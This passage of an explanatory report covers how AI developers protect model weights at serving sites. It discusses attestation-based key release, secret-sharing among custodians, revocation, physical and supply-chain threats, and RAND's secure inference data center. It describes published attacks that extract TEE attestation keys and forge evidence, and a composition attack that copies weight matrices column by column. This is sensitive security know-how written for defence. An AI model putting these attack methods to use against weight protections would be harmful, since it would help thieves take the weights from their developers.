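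2. The developer encrypts the model and writes the policy for releasing its key. Someone who steals the site's disks gets only encrypted files.
3. The site's operator starts the CVM from the approved image, with confidential computing turned on in the processor and the GPU. This keeps the host from reading the weights after decryption.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, in this case a random number that it has never used before. The machine must include it in the signed evidence, so an attacker can't record a good machine's answer and replay it later.
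5. The CVM collects evidence from both the processor and the GPU. Without the GPU's evidence, an operator could attach a GPU with its protections off to a genuine CVM and read the weights from the GPU's memory.
6. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates, which stops an attacker from installing an old version with a known flaw.
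7. The broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key over an encrypted channel that ends inside the CVM. The host carries the message but can't read it.
8. The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

An attacker who controls the host could exploit the channel in step 7 by forwarding a genuine CVM's evidence with the attacker's own public key. The broker would then encrypt the decryption key for the attacker. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how to prevent this. The TEE creates a new key pair and puts the public key in the signed evidence, so the attacker can't replace it without invalidating the signature.

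NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must fail closed, meaning the broker withholds the key if any check fails. An attacker can therefore cause an outage by corrupting the evidence, but the developer can recover from that, unlike a theft of the weights.

Attestation proves that a machine loaded the approved image, not that the image is safe. If an attacker inserts malicious code before the developer signs the image, every serving site will run that code and still pass every check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which two parties separately compile the same source code and compare the results. They also note that the image can be a generic loader that opens many models. Such a loader rarely has to change, so experts have time to audit each version.

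### Where the machine decrypts the weights

An accelerator, such as a GPU, does most of a model's arithmetic and needs unencrypted weights to do it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to supply them to an accelerator that has its own TEE.

In the first design, the broker releases the key only to the accelerator. The processor passes along the encrypted weights but can't read them, so it needs no TEE. In the second design, the processor's TEE receives the key and decrypts the weights. It then re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the accelerator and sends them to the accelerator, which decrypts them.

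The table shows which parts the developer has to trust, meaning that an attacker who corrupts one of them may be able to get the weights.

| Part of the system | Decryption only in the accelerator | Decryption in the processor first |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's chip, firmware and signing key | Trusted | Trusted |
| Programs that run on the accelerator | Trusted | Trusted |
| Processor's chip, firmware and signing key | Not trusted | Trusted |
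| Operating system and model server in the processor's TEE | Not trusted | Trusted |
| Encryption between processor and accelerator | Not trusted | Trusted |
| Verifier, key broker and build environment | Trusted | Trusted |
| Host's operating system and administrators | Not trusted | Not trusted |

The first path leaves an attacker fewer targets but requires more from the accelerator. The host processor normally sends the accelerator programs as well as data, and a malicious program could read the weights and return them disguised as answers. If the host is untrusted, the accelerator must therefore check every program before running it.

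NVIDIA's architecture and the design in Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) both use the second path. In Red Hat's description, the GPU decrypts the weights into a region of memory that hardware firewalls protect from the host. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access unencrypted weights to be inside the attested boundary. On this path, these components include the model server and all the libraries it loads.

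The cloud company Corvex (2026) advertises the first path, claiming that its service decrypts weights only inside the GPU and never puts them in ordinary system memory in readable form. This is the vendor's own description, and the service still uses a TEE on the processor.

Some accelerators, including Google's TPUs as of October 2025, have no TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which only the processor's TEE may use the accelerator, but the weights travel between the two unencrypted. They warn that this is "not airtight". A developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip could have weaker protection on some machines than on others, and a thief would target the weaker machines.

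Releasing the key is harder for large models because they must be split across several accelerators. The GPU in NVIDIA's validated configuration holds 96 GB, so 1 TB of weights needs at least 11 GPUs. Each accelerator will hold part of the model, so the broker should require evidence from every one in the group before releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their analysis.

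### Who controls the master key

A broker usually keeps one master key that unlocks the encrypted data keys sent with the packages, so whoever controls it can open all of those packages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the master key.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud company's own key service, in an account that belongs to the developer. However, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon, for example, can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key policy to allow their own requests, and decrypt the model without attacking any trusted execution environment (TEE). An attacker who controls the cloud company could do the same.

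If the developer runs the key service on its own machine, the cloud company has no role in releasing the key. The developer must then build a secure service, protect its connection to the serving site and check attestation evidence correctly, all of which are easy to get wrong.

The service can also run inside the TEE at the serving site and generate the master key there, so that no person ever has it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's recommendations for its two highest security levels effectively require this. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so they lose the key when the power fails. The TEE would then have to create a new key pair, and the developer would have to encrypt the data key again with the new public key. The message containing the encrypted data key is only a few kilobytes, so it fits easily through a capped link.

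In NVIDIA's procedure, the developer loads its keys and policy into a key service on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Conclusion* states that the developer still controls the keys, which is true only if the customer can't open the device or change its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the guarantee fails if someone other than the model's owner runs the key service and only software protects its policy.

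### Splitting the key among five custodians

A developer can avoid keeping the whole key in one place by splitting it. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key into shares so that, for example, any three of five custodians can rebuild it but any two together learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. A machine picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and forms the curve

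f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17).

The first custodian gets f(1) = 15, and the others get 16, 10, 14 and 11. The key is f(0). Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can calculate it. For the first three, the calculation is

3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7.

If only the first two holders cooperate, the missing share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each value would give a different key. A real system replaces 17 with a prime larger than any 256-bit key.

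If an attacker compromises each custodian independently with a probability of 5 percent, the chance of getting at least three shares is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 percent.

Release fails when at least three custodians are unavailable. If each is unavailable 10 percent of the time, the same formula with 0.1 and 0.9 gives a failure probability of about 0.9 percent.

| Custodians needed | Chance that the key is exposed | Chance that release fails |
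|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |

Requiring three of five custodians keeps the key more secret and delays fewer releases than any option in the rows above it. Requiring four of five makes the key far more secret still, but about one release in twelve would have to wait for a missing custodian.

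These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each share is compromised independently. If all five custodians keep their shares in the same model of HSM, and there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker knows a secret flaw in it, the chance of exposure rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. An attacker can also accumulate shares slowly, such as by stealing one a year. The custodians can prevent this by regularly replacing all the shares without changing the key, which they do by adding a new random curve that equals 0 at x = 0 to the existing curve. Shares stolen before a replacement can't be combined with shares stolen after it to recover the key.

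A cheaper alternative is to keep the whole key in one HSM and program it to require three of five approvals. The custodians then share control of the approval but not of the key, so an attacker who breaks into the HSM or changes its rules doesn't need any of them. If the chance of that is 2 percent, the total chance of exposure is about 2.1 percent, or 18 times the chance with a split key. The export station relies on this kind of approval, but splitting the key would add little protection there because the station already has the unencrypted weights.

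The custodians also shouldn't rebuild the key on an ordinary server, because an attacker would then only have to break into that server. Each custodian should instead run a separate broker that checks the serving machine's evidence and encrypts the custodian's share with the public key in that evidence, so that the shares can be combined only inside the TEE. Each broker also needs its own verifier, since an attacker who corrupted a verifier used by all of them could collect all five shares.

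Splitting each package's data key is safer than splitting the master key, because a machine that rebuilt the master key could open every other package too. In the earlier example of 12 releases to ten sites, the developer makes 120 data keys a year. Storing five 32-byte shares of each key takes only 19 KB in total.

People can't approve every key release by hand. If each of the ten sites has 1,000 machines that restart once a month, the brokers receive 120,000 requests a year, or about 330 a day. The custodians should personally approve each new model and each policy change, and let their brokers answer start-up requests automatically. Automated brokers are also more reliable than people. If each is down 1 percent of the time, three of the five will be down at once for about one start-up in 100,000.

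### One key per site, per machine or per start-up

The developer must also decide how many machines may share one data key. The table assumes a 1 TB package and 1,000 machines at one site, each restarting once a month.

| Scope of a data key | What a stolen key opens | Encryption needed |
|---|---|---|
| One site | The site's package, including any recording made on the way | Once per release |
| One machine | That machine's copy | 1,000 times per release, with 1,000 TB of storage |
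| One start-up | The copy prepared for that start | 12,000 times a year |

A narrow key, which decrypts only the copy of the weights encrypted for one machine, helps when an attacker can leak a key but not a terabyte. A 32-byte key gets through the site's outbound cap almost instantly, and if it were a site-wide key, an accomplice who had recorded the package in transit could then decrypt it. The copy that a narrow key decrypts has never left the site, so the thief would still have to get the full terabyte past the cap. A narrow key doesn't stop an attacker who has broken into a TEE from reading the weights, because they are already unencrypted there.

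The site can get most of this benefit by re-encrypting the package when it arrives. A machine with a TEE decrypts the package, encrypts it again with a new key used only at that site, and deletes the transfer key. At 2 GB per second, this takes about eight minutes. If the developer also deletes its own copies of the transfer key, a key stolen later from a serving machine can't decrypt a recording of the transfer. The drawback is that one more machine handles unencrypted weights.

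The key pair that protects the data key on its way into the TEE should be new at every start-up, which adds almost no overhead. If an attacker records the exchange and breaks into the machine a month later, the private key needed to decrypt the recording will no longer exist. Corvex uses the post-quantum method ML-KEM for this step.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using the same master key for too many copies of a model.

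### A remote broker or a local one

With a remote broker, the developer can decide whether to release the key each time a serving machine starts up. The broker should be in the isolated outer network rather than the training enclave, because serving machines would otherwise need a way to send their evidence into the enclave.

The messages are small enough for a capped link. If each machine's evidence is 10 KB, a site that restarts 1,000 machines after a power failure has to send 10 MB, which takes about 13 minutes at 100 kilobits per second. If the link fails, machines that are already running can continue, but no machine can restart.

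A site with no outside connection needs a local broker. The broker's lists of approved software and revoked certificates go out of date between deliveries, so it may accept a software version that the developer already knows is flawed. An attacker who captures the site gets the package, the machines and the broker together.

Splitting the key between the site and the developer doesn't avoid this trade-off. If rebuilding the key takes three of five shares and the site holds two, an attacker who captures the site can't rebuild it, but neither can the site's staff when the link to the developer is down. If the site holds three, both the staff and an attacker who captures the site can restart the model without the developer.

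Remote control of the key seems clearly better for sites with a link, because an attack on the site alone isn't enough to get the key from the brokers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt weights. That would suit an isolated site that starts its machines in scheduled batches, but it is less practical at a large site, where hardware may fail every day.

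### Short leases and the limits of revocation

A developer can release a key for a limited time. With a 24-hour lease, for example, a serving machine must send new evidence every day, or its software erases the key and the weights. The software needs a clock that the host can't adjust, because an operator could otherwise extend the lease indefinitely by setting the clock back. Short leases also make the broker more critical, since a broker outage longer than the lease shuts down the whole site.

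Renewal is useful mainly when the developer's policy has changed. If someone discovers a flaw in a firmware version, the developer removes that version from the approved list, and every machine still running it loses its key within a day. Renewal is less likely to reveal an intruder, because the evidence usually contains a hash of the software the machine loaded at start-up, and that hash doesn't change if an attacker later takes over the running program.

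Revocation means removing a machine, a site or a software version from the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack, in which the attacker starts a retired image that has a known flaw but still has a valid signature and runs in a genuine TEE. If the developer forgot to remove the image's hash from the policy, the broker sends the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to get the weights.

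None of these measures can recall weights that someone has already copied. They also can't help if a thief has the data key and a recording of the encrypted package, because deleting the broker's copy of the key doesn't delete the thief's. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key doesn't help either, since the thief can still decrypt the old recording. The developer can only protect the next release, by encrypting it with a new key and refusing to send that key to the compromised site.

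An attacker who controls the software inside the TEE can ignore the end of the lease, so staff must also be able to cut the machine's power. How much of the model this protects depends on the speed of the outbound link. Under the illustrative cap of 100 kilobits per second, a thief can copy only about a thousandth of a 1 TB model in 24 hours, but over a fast link they can copy the whole model well before the lease ends.

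### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for conditional key release. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), a developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machines prove they meet those conditions. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions later change.

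The exchange closely resembles NVIDIA's, but the processor must supply evidence and the GPU must do so only if the policy requires it. As in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the signed evidence includes a transport key for the machine's current start-up, so only that machine can read the decryption key.

The standard is still a preview for developers, and the evidence that it works on real hardware comes from OPAQUE. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is evidence that others can reproduce the software, but both builds could contain the same flaw.

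The public version demonstrates much less. Help Net Security reports that its introductory example runs the broker and the serving software in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks also use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the code follows the protocol's rules, but a developer still has to run a separate test on the machines it plans to use.

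Help Net Security also points out a weakness that testing cannot remove. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false evidence on an ordinary computer, and the broker cannot tell that signature from a real one. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE refers to their work without claiming to have solved the problem. NVIDIA's procedure has the same weakness. Requiring evidence from both the processor and the GPU may force the attacker to extract two keys. Splitting the decryption key among five custodians doesn't help, because all five brokers would find the signatures on the same forged evidence valid and send their shares.

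## How well can the receiving data center protect the weights once they are decrypted?

Once a serving machine has the decryption key, it keeps the decrypted weights in memory for as long as it runs, which may be months. An attacker can then steal the weights by reading them from memory and getting them out of the building, without having to steal a key or intercept a package.

The machine's trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent unauthorized reading of its memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE decrypts data only when a computation needs it. But the chip works on unencrypted weights, so a flaw in the chip or in the program running on it could expose them.

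### RAND's conditions for relying on a TEE

RAND (2024) included confidential computing in its benchmarks for Security Levels 4 and 5. To rely on it, RAND requires that the TEE be protected against physical attack, that its keys be created inside it and stay there, and that it run only code the developer has audited and signed. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production, but the experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step.

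NVIDIA's key-release procedure doesn't meet the condition on keys, because a broker outside the TEE holds the key first. A serving site can correct this after delivery by re-encrypting the weights with a new key created inside a TEE. RAND's Level 5 benchmark also rules out any other way of recovering a key, so if five custodians hold shares of the delivery key, they should destroy those shares once the site has re-encrypted the weights. An unrecoverable key is acceptable at a serving site because if a power failure erases it, the developer only has to send another package.

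The condition on code is hard to meet. The serving program can read all the weights, and the TEE hides what that program does from the data center's staff. NVIDIA's protections don't cover a malicious software image from the model's developer or a flaw in the serving program, so the developer has to find both. Much of the program's code usually comes from outside the company. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack in which a malicious package called torchtriton got into the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. A developer that built its serving image during the attack could have signed an image containing that package.

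### What current accelerators lack

Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator to protect the weights without relying on its host computer. It should decrypt the weights itself and re-encrypt anything it stores where the host can read it. Accelerators that share a model should check each other's identity directly and encrypt the links between them. The cores and memory that hold unencrypted data also need tamper protection.

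NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor to keep the host out of the chips' memory and to check their code. An attacker who breaks the TEE in the Intel or AMD processor may therefore be able to reach the weights on an NVIDIA chip, even if that chip has no flaw of its own.

Thiergart and colleagues also object that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks a product should resist. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels (such as timing that reveals secrets), and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. An SL5 attacker could try all three.

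Another gap is the composition attack, Thiergart and colleagues' term for combining several permitted operations to get data out. Suppose a signed program multiplies a weight matrix *W* by a list of numbers *x* and returns the result. If *x* has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the result is the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, and 8,192 such requests copy a matrix with 8,192 columns. A signature check would approve every request. Ordinary users can't do this because they send only text, but an attacker who controls the host might be able to choose the accelerator's inputs.

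Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor and has the accelerator's firmware attest to the sequence of tasks it runs. The other is to combine many small operations into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and verify that no combination of these programs can leak data. In the matrix example, a fused kernel would take in text and return text, so nobody outside could see the result of any individual multiplication. A developer can build fused kernels without waiting for a chip maker, but may have to repeat the work for each new architecture.

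Newer chips may close part of the gap. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, as encrypting data across a whole rack. That would help protect the links between accelerators, which carry 3.6 terabytes per second per chip, twice as much as Blackwell's. At that speed, a 1 TB model could cross a link in about 0.3 seconds, so an unencrypted link would be a valuable target for an attacker. Rack-wide encryption doesn't by itself make the accelerator independent of the main processor or protect it from someone who opens the server. A developer should get evidence on both points before relying on Rubin against an SL5 attacker. New hardware features take years to develop, so the chips that could meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 are probably already being designed.

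### Published attacks on TEEs

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models partly because these attacks used to be expensive. Earlier work estimated that the equipment for one type cost about $170,000. In 2025, researchers showed that similar attacks can cost less than a laptop.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, lists a paper on the BadRAM attack at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading peer-reviewed conference, and papers on the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks at the 2026 conference. A paper on a fourth attack, WireTap, appeared at another peer-reviewed conference in 2025. In the table, SGX is Intel's older technology for protecting single programs, and TDX is its newer one for whole virtual machines.

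| Attack | Products affected | Access and equipment cost | Could the attacker forge attestation? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access, about $10 | Yes | AMD released firmware updates |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Device installed in the server, about $50 | Yes, on AMD | Both companies consider it out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Device installed in the server, under $1,000 | Yes | Intel considers it out of scope |
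| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Device installed in the server, under $1,000 | Yes | Both companies consider it out of scope |

TEE.fail is the most worrying attack for a new serving site because it works on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology discovered it, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how they forged a TDX statement that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its contents were nonsensical. They demonstrated this on test and non-production blockchain systems, not on a commercial AI service.

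The researchers also used the stolen processor keys to attack NVIDIA's confidential computing. They ran AI software on a GPU with no TEE protection while the machine still passed attestation. A thief may therefore not need to break both chips, even when a key broker requires evidence from both the processor and the GPU.

Existing servers are unlikely to get a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing the cause would require changes to the processor's memory encryption hardware. A developer that buys affected servers has to compensate for the flaw until it replaces them.

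Some attacks don't require physical access, so guards wouldn't notice them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a preprint, reports a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attack extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD gives each firmware version its own key so that customers can trust a machine again after an update, but an attacker with the seed can calculate the new key too. A developer can protect itself from this attack by refusing to release decryption keys to Milan processors.

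### Can guards keep attackers away from the machines?

TEE.fail requires installing a device in the server, and *TEE Anchor* argues that attackers can't reach servers in tightly guarded cloud data centers. This is a good argument where the attackers are burglars. The SL5 draft requires windowless rooms, entrances with two interlocking doors, and motion sensors inside. It follows government rules that require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is outside a locked container, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. Unencrypted weights in a running server seem closer to the first case. According to the forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so guards who meet the 5-minute limit should arrive before a burglar has finished.

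Technicians have legitimate reasons to open servers, so an insider can do so without setting off an alarm. An intelligence service can recruit a technician or get its own agent hired as one. RAND's Level 5 benchmark calls for supervising everyone who enters and inspecting the equipment regularly and rigorously. These measures make it much harder to keep a planted device in place for weeks, but they work less well if the supervisor also works for the attacker.

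Tamper detection can help protect the weights from insiders. A switch can cut the server's power when someone opens the case, and the weights soon disappear from memory. But the attestation key remains because it comes from secrets built into the processor. An attacker could later extract that key, forge attestation evidence and request the weights again. The switch should therefore also send a signal to the key broker, which then rejects attestations from that processor until staff have investigated.

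Guards at the serving site also can't stop an attacker from using their own server elsewhere. If the broker accepts any genuine processor of an approved type, an attacker can buy an identical server, extract the processor's key in a laboratory and use it to forge evidence. With a copy of the encrypted package and a way to contact the broker, the attacker could then get the decryption key and read the weights. To prevent this, the developer should register the serial number of every processor it uses and reject all others. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related solution in which an organization vouches for its own machines.

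Registration protects the developer only if its own servers had not been compromised before they arrived. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, and they warn that states target it. An attacker who gains access to a server in a warehouse can copy its attestation key, remove the copying equipment and let the shipment continue. An X-ray on arrival would not reveal the attack, because no added hardware remains in the server. Choosing servers at random doesn't help a large site much. If an attacker has copied the keys of 1 percent of the servers in a warehouse, a site that buys 1,000 of them gets ten compromised ones on average. The chance that it gets none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent.

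The best protection against a stolen key is to make it useless outside the building. A broker can accept only requests that arrive over a cable from the guarded room. Custodians can also install a small security module in each rack after delivery and have the broker require its signature too. An attacker who copied a processor's key in a warehouse would still have to get into the room or take over a machine there, which makes guards much more useful.

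### The rest of the serving site

A serving site has many other computers that could give an attacker a way in. In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones, and a release package would pass through three of them. It arrives in the access zone, where a data transfer machine handles large files from outside. It stays encrypted in the storage zone and is decrypted in the computing zone, where the model runs. For some high-security sites, Guo and Tomlinson suggest limiting the data rate into and out of the building.

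The management zone never needs access to the weights, but it controls the machines that hold them. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. It works independently of the operating system, and it can install firmware and control how the server starts. Guo and Tomlinson list flaws that have allowed outsiders to take over such controllers completely. Malicious firmware can remain after the operating system is reinstalled or even after the disk is replaced.

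Attestation can detect altered firmware only if the evidence includes a hash of that firmware. A developer should therefore check that the broker's policy covers the management controller as well as the processor and GPU. The developer should also keep the management network inside the guarded area, even though engineers then have to travel to the site for some repairs.

Running someone else's model also creates what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Customers want to keep their requests private, the developer wants to protect its weights, and the operator wants protection from malicious code that either of them might bring in. Confidential computing helps the customers and the developer, but it makes malicious code harder for the operator to catch because the operator can't inspect what runs inside a TEE. In NVIDIA's architecture for customers' own data centers, the developer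 can't see the requests or answers either. Any classifier that blocks dangerous requests must therefore run inside the TEE, and the developer can't watch ordinary traffic for new ways of evading it.

Guo and Tomlinson also want a person to give final approval before a model goes into production. At a serving site, that person could compare the model's hash with the developer's signed release record. If an insider at the training site had released the wrong model, the approver at the serving site might notice.

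The draft leaves the building, the power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. It therefore covers little of what RAND's physical condition requires, and a cloud company can follow it closely and still be unprepared for the attacks in the table. Guo and Tomlinson, whose work was open for public comment until September 25, 2026, write that AI data centers still lack established security standards of their own.

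### RAND's secure inference data center

In 2024 RAND recommended building something like a hardware security module for AI, a sealed device that would hold the weights and let users do nothing except run the model. The secure inference data center RAND proposed in August 2026 applies much the same idea to a whole building. It is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and the data users send to the model.

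Partitioning divides the site into zones that have only the data and connections they need. RAND's public summary doesn't list the zones, but a simple version could have three. An intake zone receives requests and rejects anything that isn't plain text of the permitted length. Diodes carry the accepted requests into an inference zone, which holds the weights. Other diodes carry the answers out to a release zone, which limits how much data leaves. An attacker who captures the intake zone gets no answers, and one who captures the release zone can't send commands to the machines that hold the weights.

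The zones exchange messages under formally verified protocols, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that the rules always hold. The proof covers every possible message, whereas testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, because a message of only 4,096 bytes can take 2³²⁷⁶⁸ forms. If the proof shows that the inference zone never treats a request as a command, this holds however cleverly the request is written.

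Such proofs take a lot of work. The best-known one, for the operating system kernel seL4, took about 20 person-years to cover fewer than 10,000 lines of code. That helps explain why RAND wants only minimal, purpose-built features and reserves formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. A proof also doesn't cover a chip that differs from its design or a danger that nobody included in the specification. RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit" because it runs from the first security goals down to the hardware.

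*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from five months earlier, helps explain these choices. It describes work on protecting an AI data center from a state. The slides don't mention the later report, but Comer works at RAND and the two designs are very similar. Comer and Young started with the losses they wanted to prevent, rather than listing threats and adding a control for each one, as security teams usually do. They then described the steps a data center needs to do its job and removed every step and feature it could do without. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

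Their design has no network connections, runs fixed software, and tolerates delays and interruptions. It restricts what people may bring in and keeps as few people as possible on site. RAND's later version allows limited connectivity, presumably through its diodes.

RAND's summary doesn't explain how new weights enter the building or how staff update the software. Comer and Young's rules suggest that couriers would bring the weights on physical media, as the SL5 draft requires for large transfers between enclaves. The existing software could probably run new weights for the same architecture, but a new architecture would need new software, and engineers would have to repeat any proofs that depended on the old version.

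Fixed software also makes security flaws harder to correct. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. An isolated site is hard to reach, but its users still send it text, and a flaw in the program that reads that text would remain until the next approved update. The site needs a plan for switching off while it waits for that update, which is workable only if its users can tolerate interruptions.

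Restricting access to the servers means that broken machines stay broken for longer. Suppose a site needs 1,000 working servers, and 5 percent of the remaining servers fail each year. To last three years without repairs, it has to start with 1,000 ÷ 0.95³, or about 1,167 servers. The extra 17 percent seems worth the money, because no technician would have to open a server in that time, and physical attacks on a TEE require someone to reach the inside of the machine.

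The site can also tightly limit how much data leaves. For researchers who run their own code on a model, RAND suggested in 2024 that total output could stay below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 10 GB a year, or about 27 MB a day. At 4 bytes per token, that allows about 6,800 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each. RAND also advised developers to assume that a thief might need a tenth of the file or less, which would reduce the limit to about 680 answers a day. Either number might be enough for a group of government analysts but is far too small for a public chatbot.

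RAND recommends these sites for only a few uses. One is emergency response, a slightly odd choice for a design that accepts delays, though an agency planning an evacuation could perhaps wait a few minutes for an answer. RAND considers the technology ready but recommends starting detailed design work and prototypes, which suggests that the facility exists mainly as a design. Its security remains a well-reasoned prediction until independent teams have tried to break into a real facility.

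### The same model in a cloud region

Most developers would find it much easier to use an ordinary cloud region (a group of a cloud company's data centers) and rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs). In NVIDIA's version, Kubernetes, the standard scheduling software, still assigns each program to a server, but each program runs in its own confidential virtual machine.

The table compares such a region with the kind of facility that RAND and Comer and Young describe.

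| | Secure inference data center | Cloud region with TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, with delays | Continuous |
| Software | Fixed | Updated often, with a new approved hash each time |
| Connections | Few or none, controlled by diodes | Fast two-way links to the internet |
| Physical deliveries | Tightly restricted | A steady flow of servers and spare parts |
| People on site | As few as possible | The cloud company's staff and contractors |
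| If someone breaks a server's TEE | The weights still have to get past the diodes and the output limit | The weights may be able to leave over a fast link within minutes |

The difference in the last row matters most against an SL5 attacker. The cloud region depends on the TEE to protect the weights from its own staff, and published attacks show that someone with physical access can break it cheaply. The secure site can use the same chips with the same flaws, because the TEE is only one of several barriers there. A cloud region that relies mainly on a TEE falls far short of the eight independent layers in RAND's Level 5 benchmark.

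A TEE is still worth having in a cloud region. It stops both hackers who have taken over the host and dishonest administrators who work only through software. These attackers are much more common than a state agent with a device in a server, and a developer whose model isn't worth a top-priority operation may reasonably decide that this protection is enough. Many companies are still learning to use the technology, though. In a survey cited by VentureBeat, 18 percent of organizations said they used confidential computing in production, and another 57 percent were running pilots.

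As a compromise, a developer could also rent a separate building in a cloud region, fill it with TEE-equipped servers, employ its own vetted staff and connect the key broker only to that building. This would deal with most of the physical attacks and give the developer the region's power and cooling. But a mass-market service needs too much outgoing bandwidth for a cap to protect the weights. An attacker who took over the serving software through a malicious request could send the weights out over the same link as the customers' answers, despite the building's physical security.

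## What would an attacker have to compromise under each design?

Each way of deploying a model gives an attacker several routes to the weights. An attack tree is a diagram of these routes, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps toward it on the branches below. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one, while others are all required. The security researcher Bruce Schneier popularized the method in 1999, but safety engineers had already used similar trees for decades to work out how a reactor or an aircraft could fail.

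For a deployed model, the top of the tree is short:

theft = unencrypted weights from a running machine, OR (a copy of the encrypted package AND its data key).

Suppose the attacker can get the data key either from the export station, which creates it, or from the key broker, which releases it. Three sets of compromises are then enough:

- the running machine
- the package and the export station
- the package and the key broker

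Engineers call these minimal sets, because the theft fails if the attacker is missing any item. The package, the broker and a bribed courier would also work, but that set isn't minimal, because an attacker who already has the package doesn't need the courier. The most dangerous sets have only one item, because a single compromise is then enough to steal the weights.

RAND's Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that security is "roughly a weakest link kind of game". That holds when an attacker can choose between several routes, since blocking one leaves the others open. RAND warns, for example, that spending more on stopping malicious code doesn't make up for weak defenses against break-ins or recruited employees. But if an attack requires compromising several things together, the defender only has to protect one of them.

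### Four designs and five attackers

The comparison covers four designs:

- On-site serving: The developer serves a small group of users through a capped link, from a separate enclave at the training site.
- Courier with site key: Couriers take a drive to a guarded data center that serves the public. A hardware security module (HSM) there unlocks the data key for any machine with the right credential.
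- Link with attestation: The developer sends the package over an encrypted link to a cloud region. A single key broker releases the key to machines whose trusted execution environment (TEE) passes attestation.
- Courier with split key: Couriers take a drive to a purpose-built facility with a tight limit on outgoing data. Three of five custodians' brokers must each release a share of the key, and they answer only requests from inside the facility.

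The table leaves out direct theft of the weights from the training enclave because an attacker could do this under all four designs. "Enough alone" marks the cases where one compromise is sufficient.

| Attacker | On-site serving | Courier with site key | Link with attestation | Courier with split key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single insider | Also needs a second insider | Enough alone, if the insider runs the serving machines | Enough alone, if the insider runs the broker | Also needs accomplices |
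| An interceptor of the package | No package leaves the site | Also needs the site's HSM | Also needs the broker or forged attestation | Also needs three key shares |
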